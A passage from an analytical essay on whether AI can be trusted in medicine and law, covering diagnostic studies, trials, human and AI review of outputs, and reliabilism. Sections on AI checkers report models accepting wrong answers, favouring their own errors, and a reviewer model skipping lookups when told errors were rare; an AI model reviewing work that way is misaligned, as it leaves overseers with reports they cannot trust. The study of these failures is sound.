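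A high score might also come from memory, since the questions are widely available online. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The top models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests they had seen many of them before. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and this gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options.

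Memory therefore seems to help, but it can't explain most of the success. Each model correctly answered between 56% and 71% of the questions without being able to reconstruct them.

### From the diagnosis to the right action

Before any tests come back, a physician draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms. If a disease isn't on the list, the physician may never order the test for it. A study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 suggests that models are worse at making this list than at naming the disease once the results are in. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models the information from 29 cases in stages. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did poorly on the differential, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

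This is a strong reason to treat a final diagnosis as only one part of the work. It also helps explain why MAI-DxO has one of its doctors keep a list of possible diagnoses and another argue against the leading one.

Models can also choose treatments well. 冯 (2026), in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, reports on two studies published in *Nature* in June. In one, Google's AMIE system and 21 general practitioners managed 100 simulated patients over several visits. AMIE matched the physicians overall and did better at choosing precise treatments and following guidelines.

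The other study tested MIRA, an agent from Heidelberg University Hospital, on more than 500 emergency cases from real hospital records. MIRA could choose from over 85,000 tests, drugs, operations and other orders. It diagnosed 87.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians, though the cases covered only eight diagnoses. Despite this accuracy, MIRA left out nearly half of the relevant procedures. It requested 53.5% of them, while the physicians requested 38.3%.

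Omissions like these accounted for most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark discussed earlier. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a blood clot in a patient's leg and recommends a suitable drug at the normal dose, but doesn't suggest checking the patient's kidneys. If the kidneys clear the drug too slowly, it can build up and cause serious bleeding. A grader who looked only for false statements would miss the omission, because everything the model wrote might be true of most patients.

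NOHARM can detect such errors because physicians judged the harm of taking or not taking each possible action. These judgments are expensive to collect and depend on the physicians thinking of every important action. NOHARM still seems a much better basis for a hospital's decision than exam accuracy, which may not count a missed kidney test at all, or may count it the same as a missed fact about a rare enzyme.

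### When patients ask for themselves

Physicians know which details a model needs, but most patients don't. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what difference this makes in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some people got help from one of three models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

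When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the models' medical knowledge failed to reach people through conversation. People often left out symptoms, so the models had less to work with than when they received the full description. Most conversations included a relevant condition at some point, but the models also suggested wrong ones, and people couldn't always tell which suggestion to accept. A licensing exam doesn't test whether people report all the symptoms or can choose among a model's suggestions.

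The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all came out in the spring of 2024. Today's models are far better and may ask more useful questions. The people in the study were also acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully. So the exact figures are probably out of date. But the study shows that a model's score when tested alone can be very different from the results people get when they use it, and MAI-DxO's 83% is also a score for the system alone.

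### Trials with real patients

Some tools have become part of ordinary care. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. They compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it.

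This is some of the best evidence that language models improve care in practice, and the models have advanced a lot since. The tool also requires less trust than MAI-DxO would, because the clinician makes the decision and the model only comments on it.

The effect on patients' health was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with AI said they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was too small to rule out chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two such rates, a study needs about this many patients in each group:

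n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a tool that prevents many errors may barely change the average outcome. If the rate of poor outcomes fell from 4.3% to 3.8%, a study would need about 24,000 patients in each group to detect the change reliably. A study that finds no difference in health may therefore be too small to detect one.

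Breast cancer screening in Sweden provides stronger evidence about health, although the AI there reads X-ray images and isn't a language model. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether an image needed one radiologist or two. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and the radiologists had 44% fewer images to read.

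Those figures alone don't show that the women were better off, since the extra cancers might have been harmless. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 1.76 in the group without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI didn't cause radiologists to miss more of the dangerous cancers.

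Results were less favourable at four clinics in Poland that introduced AI to help physicians spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, physicians found at least one growth that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The physicians may have come to depend on the AI, but the study wasn't a randomized trial, and other changes at the clinics could also explain the fall. If dependence is the cause, a trial that measured only examinations with AI would have missed the harm.

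### The outcome that nobody sees

The effect of a piece of advice on a patient is the difference between two outcomes:

effect = health after following the advice − health after the alternative

Doctors can observe how a patient does after the treatment given, but not how the same patient would have done with a different one. Suppose 100 patients follow a model's advice and 70 recover. If 80 would have recovered with a different treatment, the advice did harm, but no one can identify the patients it hurt. The 30 who stayed ill might well blame the disease. Randomized trials can estimate the average difference between treatments, but they can't show what would have happened to a particular patient.

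Even diagnoses, which seem easier to check, can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 40 of them, along with 60 healthy people, and the hospital tests everyone flagged and confirms the 40 cases. The other ten patients go home. Unless they come back, the model will have found every known case in the hospital's records, although its true detection rate is 80%. The hospital could discover this by testing a random sample of the 900 patients the model cleared, but only about one in 90 would have the disease, so it would need to test many healthy people to find a few misses.

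Unnecessary treatment is even harder to detect. Some breast cancers found by screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. A woman who has surgery for one will probably believe that the surgery saved her life, and no later test can show that it didn't.

The tired man's case could go wrong in the same way. If his physician follows the exam answer, the man has a bowel examination, which finds no cancer. He starts taking iron tablets, which replace the iron he is losing, and after a few weeks he has more energy. He and his physician conclude that the treatment worked, but he is still taking the painkillers and the ulcer is still bleeding.

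## Whether human or AI review catches the errors that remain

Premise 5 is that a person or another model will catch the remaining errors before they do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems already in use, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs enough time, knowledge of the subject, access to the evidence and some reason to doubt the output. Attorneys who review default judgments for a Los Angeles court, without AI, lack time and a reason for doubt, and they miss errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports that they spend about four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. They know the law and have the whole file, but a file averages 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds a page. The debtor isn't there to object,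 so nobody has given them a reason to doubt the claim. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had granted every one, although six had defects that should have led it to refuse.

Reviewers have the most trouble getting evidence of an error when an output leaves something out. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent. Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the output points to it. This is true for a reviewer who relies on the brief alone, but an experienced lawyer may already know the missing case.

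### Why better models are harder to check

The number of errors that survive review is

outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The table compares two models whose work goes to the same reviewer. The catch rates are illustrative.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors | 50 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 |
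| Errors that survive | 20 | 7 |
| Outputs reviewed per error caught | 33 | 333 |

The better model is still safer. Even with no review, only ten errors would get through, half as many as before. But catching each error now takes ten times as much review, and a manager who sees only three corrections in 1,000 outputs may well stop paying for the review.

Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos in which researchers had planted errors. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. If better models make fewer glaring mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind people miss. Reviewers also pay less attention as they come to trust a system. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked a system's work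 at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Checking less can also be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search with diminishing returns and works out how long it should last:

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below a certain threshold. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and a missed error loses 600 minutes, so the threshold is about 0.85%. At an error rate of 5%, the best checking time is about nine minutes per output, which catches 83% of the errors. At 1%, it is only 50 seconds, which catches 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of outputs still go out wrong.

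A better model therefore saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate drops below the threshold. This exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that each output contains at most one error that matters. The formula also requires the reviewer to know the error rate. By the rule of three, a firm would have to fully check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to show that the rate is below 0.85%.

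Lijo also tested what happens when an AI reviewer's estimate of the error rate is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed. It had the time, knowledge and evidence to catch the others, but the low stated rate gave it no reason to doubt the figures. A warning that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped.

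### How well experts catch planted errors

Researchers often measure human review by planting errors, so that they know what the reviewer should find. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI. The specialists had proposed the reports' questions themselves, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had altered, for instance by reversing cause and effect. The specialists knew the tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

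That figure is the share of all claims the specialists judged correctly, not the share of errors they caught. Of the 143 claims tested, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. The test claims were unusually hard to check, since a single one can take hours.

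Reviewers also miss errors in routine work. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*). According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors properly, which suggests a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

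A physician who misses an AI's error might have made the same mistake without AI, so experiments on automation bias test whether wrong advice makes people's judgment worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

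Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none.

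Both experiments included far more AI errors than a good system makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring pathology trial. Pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted assessments, or 0.2%. The rate is so low mainly because the model was wrong in just 120 assessments. Still, only about one in ten of its errors did this kind of harm, a much lower share than the mammogram study would suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

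Human review works especially well when the reviewer can compare the output with something they know. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, although the paper warns that omissions may still be hard to spot. Physicians in ordinary practice may also be less suggestible than those in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment. This is good evidence that the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

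### When one model checks another

AI review is cheap enough to cover every output, and developers already use model graders in training. But a model can pass many answers that an expert would fail. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 142 pieces of clinical reasoning that physicians had marked as clear failures, and gave the judges the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini, a general model, passed 47.9% of them. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialist medical model, passed all 138 for which it gave a valid score. In one case, the reasoning mentioned signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the final answer placed it further down, in the duodenum. The judges gave this wrong answer full marks, probably because the explanation was fluent and contained the right clues.

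These judges were small or old, and stronger models may be much stricter. The test also contained only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models check their own answers, both right and wrong, to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

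Each model's odds of accepting an error were also 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own rather than another model's, even though it wasn't told which model had written an answer. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, a checker that misses one error in ten, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's, leaves 0.5% of the outputs wrong. A checker that repeats the system's error 79% of the time, and passes the output whenever the two answers agree, leaves almost 4% wrong. If both learned the same outdated drug dose, the checker will confirm the system's answer, and a physician who sees the two answers match will probably become more confident in it.

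Different models find different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, while all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that all measures were reported, and no system flagged that some might be missing.

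More reviewers also produce more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. False alarms were a clear problem when *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would have to investigate every warning, and might start to ignore them after repeated false alarms.

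### The economics of checking

Review limits how much time AI can save. Lijo illustrates this with figures from GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all could work at most

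404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.6

times as fast. A model that wrote its drafts instantly would raise this only to 3.7. Making review faster, or skipping it, would save far more time.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of the whole economy on this limit. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify are safe to hand over. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are dangerous, and the paper calls this category the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm can profit from using unchecked output on these tasks because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the loss.

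For example, suppose a firm pays $30 to review each output, 1% of outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Each error that escapes costs $10,000, of which the firm pays $1,000 and its clients the rest. Reviewing one output prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $60, of harm, so it is worth the $30. But it saves the firm only $6, so the firm is better off skipping review. The small fines for unchecked citations can give lawyers a similar incentive. Competition adds to the pressure. Another person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that without AI tools "we will be behind" because others are using them.

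Catalini and colleagues expect skilled reviewers to become scarcer too, because people learn to spot mistakes by doing junior work, which firms are now giving to AI. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, that "the ladder is breaking". He and his colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

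The incentive problem is convincing, but the claim that the gap between automation and verification will keep widening is less certain, because it comes from a theoretical model and the cost of checking can also fall. Catalini and colleagues themselves suggest tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can follow, simulated practice for junior staff, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails. Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

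### Making errors easier to catch

One remedy is to retrieve the original documents and show them next to the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

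Retrieval fails as a check when a source appears to support a wrong answer. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been quicker to see support for it. Other ways of explaining AI advice can also fail to protect against errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm.

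An independent source is a better check than a second document with the same origin. If a bakery's loan application and its accounts both take their sales figure from the owner, a model that compares them will find that they agree even if the figure is wrong. Calling the hotel that buys the bread would test the figure, but it takes time. For some questions, such as whether the hotel will renew its contract, no source can yet provide the answer.

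Reviewers can also divide the work into parts that are easy to check. The Los Angeles court's experimental assistant splits each debt case into seven legal requirements and smaller questions within them. In the trial of 66 law students described earlier, those with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than those without it. When the amount or type of payment requested didn't match the original complaint, they caught 94% of the defects, compared with 61% for the others. But both groups caught only half of the six cases in which the plaintiff hadn't proved it owned the debt, a question that takes more reasoning. Students with the assistant also accepted some wrong recommendations that people working alone would have avoided.

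Jin and colleagues tried a similar approach with AI reviewers. For example, if a model's answer and a rival answer place a shadow in different lungs, a fresh copy of the model, shown neither answer, reports only which side the shadow is on. In a test, this check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. The check is useful but leaves most of the errors in place. Checking each part separately also misses problems that arise only when the parts are combined. Two drugs on a prescription may each be safe at their dose but cause bleeding when taken together.

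Planted errors can show how many errors a reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 60%. If the same reviewer also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 50, so about 20 got through. This estimate is wrong if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Regular tests may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find when real errors are rare. However, the specialists in the DeepFact study knew about the hidden tests and still missed many errors, so alertness can't replace knowledge or time. A hospital that plants errors must also remove every one before a letter reaches a patient.

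Huang and colleagues' specialists did much better when they had evidence to judge. Over three further rounds, AI agents challenged the existing verdicts with reasons, and the specialists decided which side had the stronger case. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. When a specialist was right and the agent was wrong, the specialist kept the right answer about five times out of six. When both were wrong, the error always remained. Building the benchmark of 944 claims took over 400 hours of expert work. An automatic checker based on GPT-5 later scored 87.2% on the test claims, though the same checker had helped set the answers in an earlier round.

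Few firms can afford that much review for every output, so most must choose what to check. A hospital might review every AI-drafted order for blood thinners but only one in 20 appointment letters. This focuses review on the most harmful errors, as long as the hospital can tell in advance which outputs are dangerous. The hospital also needs to check a random sample of the work that looks safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 25.

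Random checks work well for common errors but poorly for rare, severe ones. Suppose that among 2,000 routine letters, one tells a patient that a chest X-ray was clear when it showed a tumour. A reviewer who reads one letter in 20 has a 95% chance of not reading that one. Even a reviewer who reads it won't notice the error without also looking at the X-ray.

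## Whether reliability alone justifies trust

Premise 6 is that people may rely on a source that is reliable enough. To test it on its own, we can assume the other five premises are true, so an AI system is right more often than the best professional, its users know this, and review catches most of its remaining errors. If nobody can say why any particular answer is right, may a doctor, a banker or a judge still act on it?

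### Knowing that a source is reliable

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to the reasons that support it. Reliabilists, most notably Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. On this view, someone who reads a good thermometer is justified in believing that it is 20 degrees outside, even if they don't know how thermometers work. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out both views and defends the internalist one.

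Premise 6 is easier to defend than pure reliabilism because the users know the system's record, and an internalist could accept that record as a reason. The dispute is then whether users need only a reason to believe the source or also a reason for the particular answer.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that having a reason to believe a source is enough to justify believing its outputs, but not acting on them. They apply this view, which they call computational reliabilism, to black boxes, systems whose inner workings no person can follow.

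A second, simpler model can't remove a black box's opacity. Suppose a black box classifies skin cancers, and a physician uses an interpretable model to explain its answer by the size, shape and colour of a mole. The physician still needs a reason to believe that this explanation describes the black box correctly. If the second model is also too complex to follow, the physician needs a third model to explain it, and so on.

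Evidence from outside a system can justify believing its results. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Its developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data. They can also test whether the results depend on a poor simplification, look at how earlier systems succeeded or failed, and ask experts to judge the system. Durán and Jongsma call these kinds of evidence "reliability indicators". A good record makes the next dose more likely to be right only if it comes from a reliable process rather than luck.

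The third step is that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for a justified action. For example, a physician may be justified in believing a diagnosis and still have to decide with the patient what to do about it.

The first step is the weakest. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomes the reliabilist approach but argues that it conflates different types of opacity and underestimates some ways of making models transparent. People can test an interpretable model like any other. If a five-question flowchart gives the same answer as the black box for 990 of 1,000 new moles, a physician has good evidence about what the black box will do, but not about how it works. Some models, such as a score that adds points for age and blood pressure, don't need an interpreter. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept transparency as one indicator among others, and in one passage call it necessary.

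So the argument mainly shows that an explanation needs its own evidence. This matters for language models, which readily explain their answers in fluent prose. Those explanations are also model outputs, and the medical studies described earlier found such explanations unstable.

### Which evidence counts

Durán and Jongsma took their indicators from work on computer simulations and acknowledged that AI would need others. When commentators in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* asked which ones, Durán and Jongsma (2021) replied in *Response to our reviewers* that the list is open and that they have not ranked its items. They accepted one commentator's suggestion that a measure of the system's uncertainty could count, though not by itself. An open list is sensible, but it gives a hospital little help when the indicators conflict, for instance when a system has excellent test results but specialists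 find its answers odd.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) later sorted the indicators into three types: technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and acceptance by a community that has debated and tested the system. An example shows why the second type matters. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network ranked a photo from the criminal group above one from the other group about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos.

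Durán argues that the network's output still does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the distance between someone's eyes has no accepted connection with either.

This conclusion is surely right, but it counts against the idea that reliability alone is enough. Under Durán's working definition, a reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and the network seems to do so, at least for photos like those in the study. Durán can reject the network only by also requiring its categories to fit scientific knowledge about crime. The user therefore needs reasons that explain how such features could be relevant, though not why a particular photo got its label.

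*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that language models will inevitably hallucinate and that nobody can trace a hallucination to a particular defect. By contrast, when the Therac-25, a radiation machine that Durán discusses, gave patients overdoses, investigators could identify bugs, cryptic error messages and missing safeguards. If the paper is right, computational reliabilism must either look inside a language model for the source of its errors or remain inadequate for rigorous science.

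For everyday use, this objection is probably too strong. A hospital can measure how often a model invents a drug interaction without knowing why. The objection is more convincing when the cases change, since someone who doesn't know what causes an error can't predict where it will occur next. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly limit any claim of reliability to a stated period and set of operating conditions. For generative AI, they want a consistent reasoning process as well as correct output.

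*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as one more indicator of reliability. This is useful evidence, but it depends on whether the comparison used the right cases.

### Reliable for which patients?

Whether a system is "right more often than the best professional" depends on how one groups the cases. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with a fever. Of these, 900 have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. A model correctly diagnoses 96% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones, while the clinic's best physician correctly diagnoses 90% and 70%. A tenth of the patients have recently travelled abroad, and half of those travellers have a rare disease.

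| Group | Patients | Model right | Physician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 904 (90.4%) | 880 (88.0%) |
| Common disease | 900 | 864 (96.0%) | 810 (90.0%) |
| Rare disease | 100 | 40 (40.0%) | 70 (70.0%) |
| Recently travelled | 100 | 68 (68.0%) | 80 (80.0%) |
| Did not travel | 900 | 836 (92.9%) | 800 (88.9%) |

The model is more reliable than the physician overall, so a clinic that always followed the more reliable of the two would follow the model for every patient. But the physician is more reliable for travellers. If the clinic followed the physician for travellers and the model for everyone else, it would be right about 80 + 836 = 916 patients, more than either the physician or the model alone.

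Each patient belongs to many groups for which an AI system has different success rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one applies to that patient. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a system may have one success rate for common diseases and another for rare ones, but a doctor can't tell which rate applies until after the diagnosis.

The natural rule of using the narrowest group the patient belongs to has two problems. Narrow groups are small, and a record of three earlier travellers over 80 with kidney disease is weak evidence. The rule is also logically flawed because it allows artificial groups, as *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates with a patient called Eric. Eric has jaundice, and 80% of people with jaundice have hepatitis, so his chance of hepatitis seems to be 80%. But he also belongs to the narrower group of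 "people with jaundice who either don't have hepatitis or are Eric", and almost nobody in that group has hepatitis. Philosophers have tried to exclude such groups, but the paper argues that their restrictions don't fully solve the problem and may discard useful information.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses disagreements between doctors and AI systems. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but which one is more reliable can change with the level of detail of the comparison.

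Engineers deal with the problem by building the group into the claim. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as its chance of giving failure-free responses over a stated number of future tasks, in stated domains and subdomains and a stated environment. This makes the claim more honest, though someone still has to choose the subdomains. Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. The example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. (A mismatch doesn't show who was right.)

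The model's reasons are useful here even to someone who cares only about reliability. If the output lists the fever and cough as the reasons for a flu diagnosis, the physician can see that the model may not have accounted for the patient's trip and can apply the 68% figure to the answer rather than the 92.9% figure.

### Human experts are opaque too

Nobody can directly inspect a human expert's reasoning either. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say how. Medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood.

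Defenders of accuracy over explanation add that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. On this view, doctors should prefer the system that does best in careful tests, because choosing a less accurate one that is easier to explain leads to more deaths.

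This argument is convincing for a system with one well-tested job. Trials tested lithium on people with a particular illness, and defenders of accuracy likewise want doctors to use an AI system only for tasks on which it has been tested. But a general language model will answer almost any medical question, including many that no trial has covered.

Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers. A surgeon's stated reason for operating may be a rationalisation, and so may a model's. People can test the model's reason more thoroughly than the surgeon's, by changing one detail of the case and running the model again a thousand times.

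People know a lot about how other people make mistakes. A physician who can explain a difficult diagnosis will rarely fail at an easy one of the same kind, but models that solve very hard problems sometimes miscount coffee mugs. People therefore know more about when to doubt an unexplained answer from an experienced colleague than one from a model.

Explanations can also change which system is best in practice. Suppose an opaque system is right in 92 of 100 cases and an explainable one in 90. If physicians can't tell which of the opaque system's answers are wrong, 92 patients get the right diagnosis. If explanations let them correct four of the explainable system's ten errors without adding new ones, 94 do. But the dermatologists described earlier often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one, so a hospital would have to measure whether explanations improve its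 physicians' diagnoses.

### A diagnosis without reasons

Suppose such a system tells a physician, correctly but without reasons, that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Durán and Jongsma use this case to show why a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Physicians who all put safety first could still disagree. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

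A simple calculation shows how they can agree on the risk and still disagree about treatment. Early treatment is worthwhile if the chance of infection, p, satisfies

p > H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of an unnecessary course of antibiotics and B is the benefit of treating a real infection early. Suppose both physicians accept the system's estimate of 20%. One thinks B is 20 times H, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and treats the baby. The other thinks B is only three times H, so the threshold is 25%, and waits. Better predictions would not resolve this disagreement unless they pushed the estimate below 5% or above 25%.

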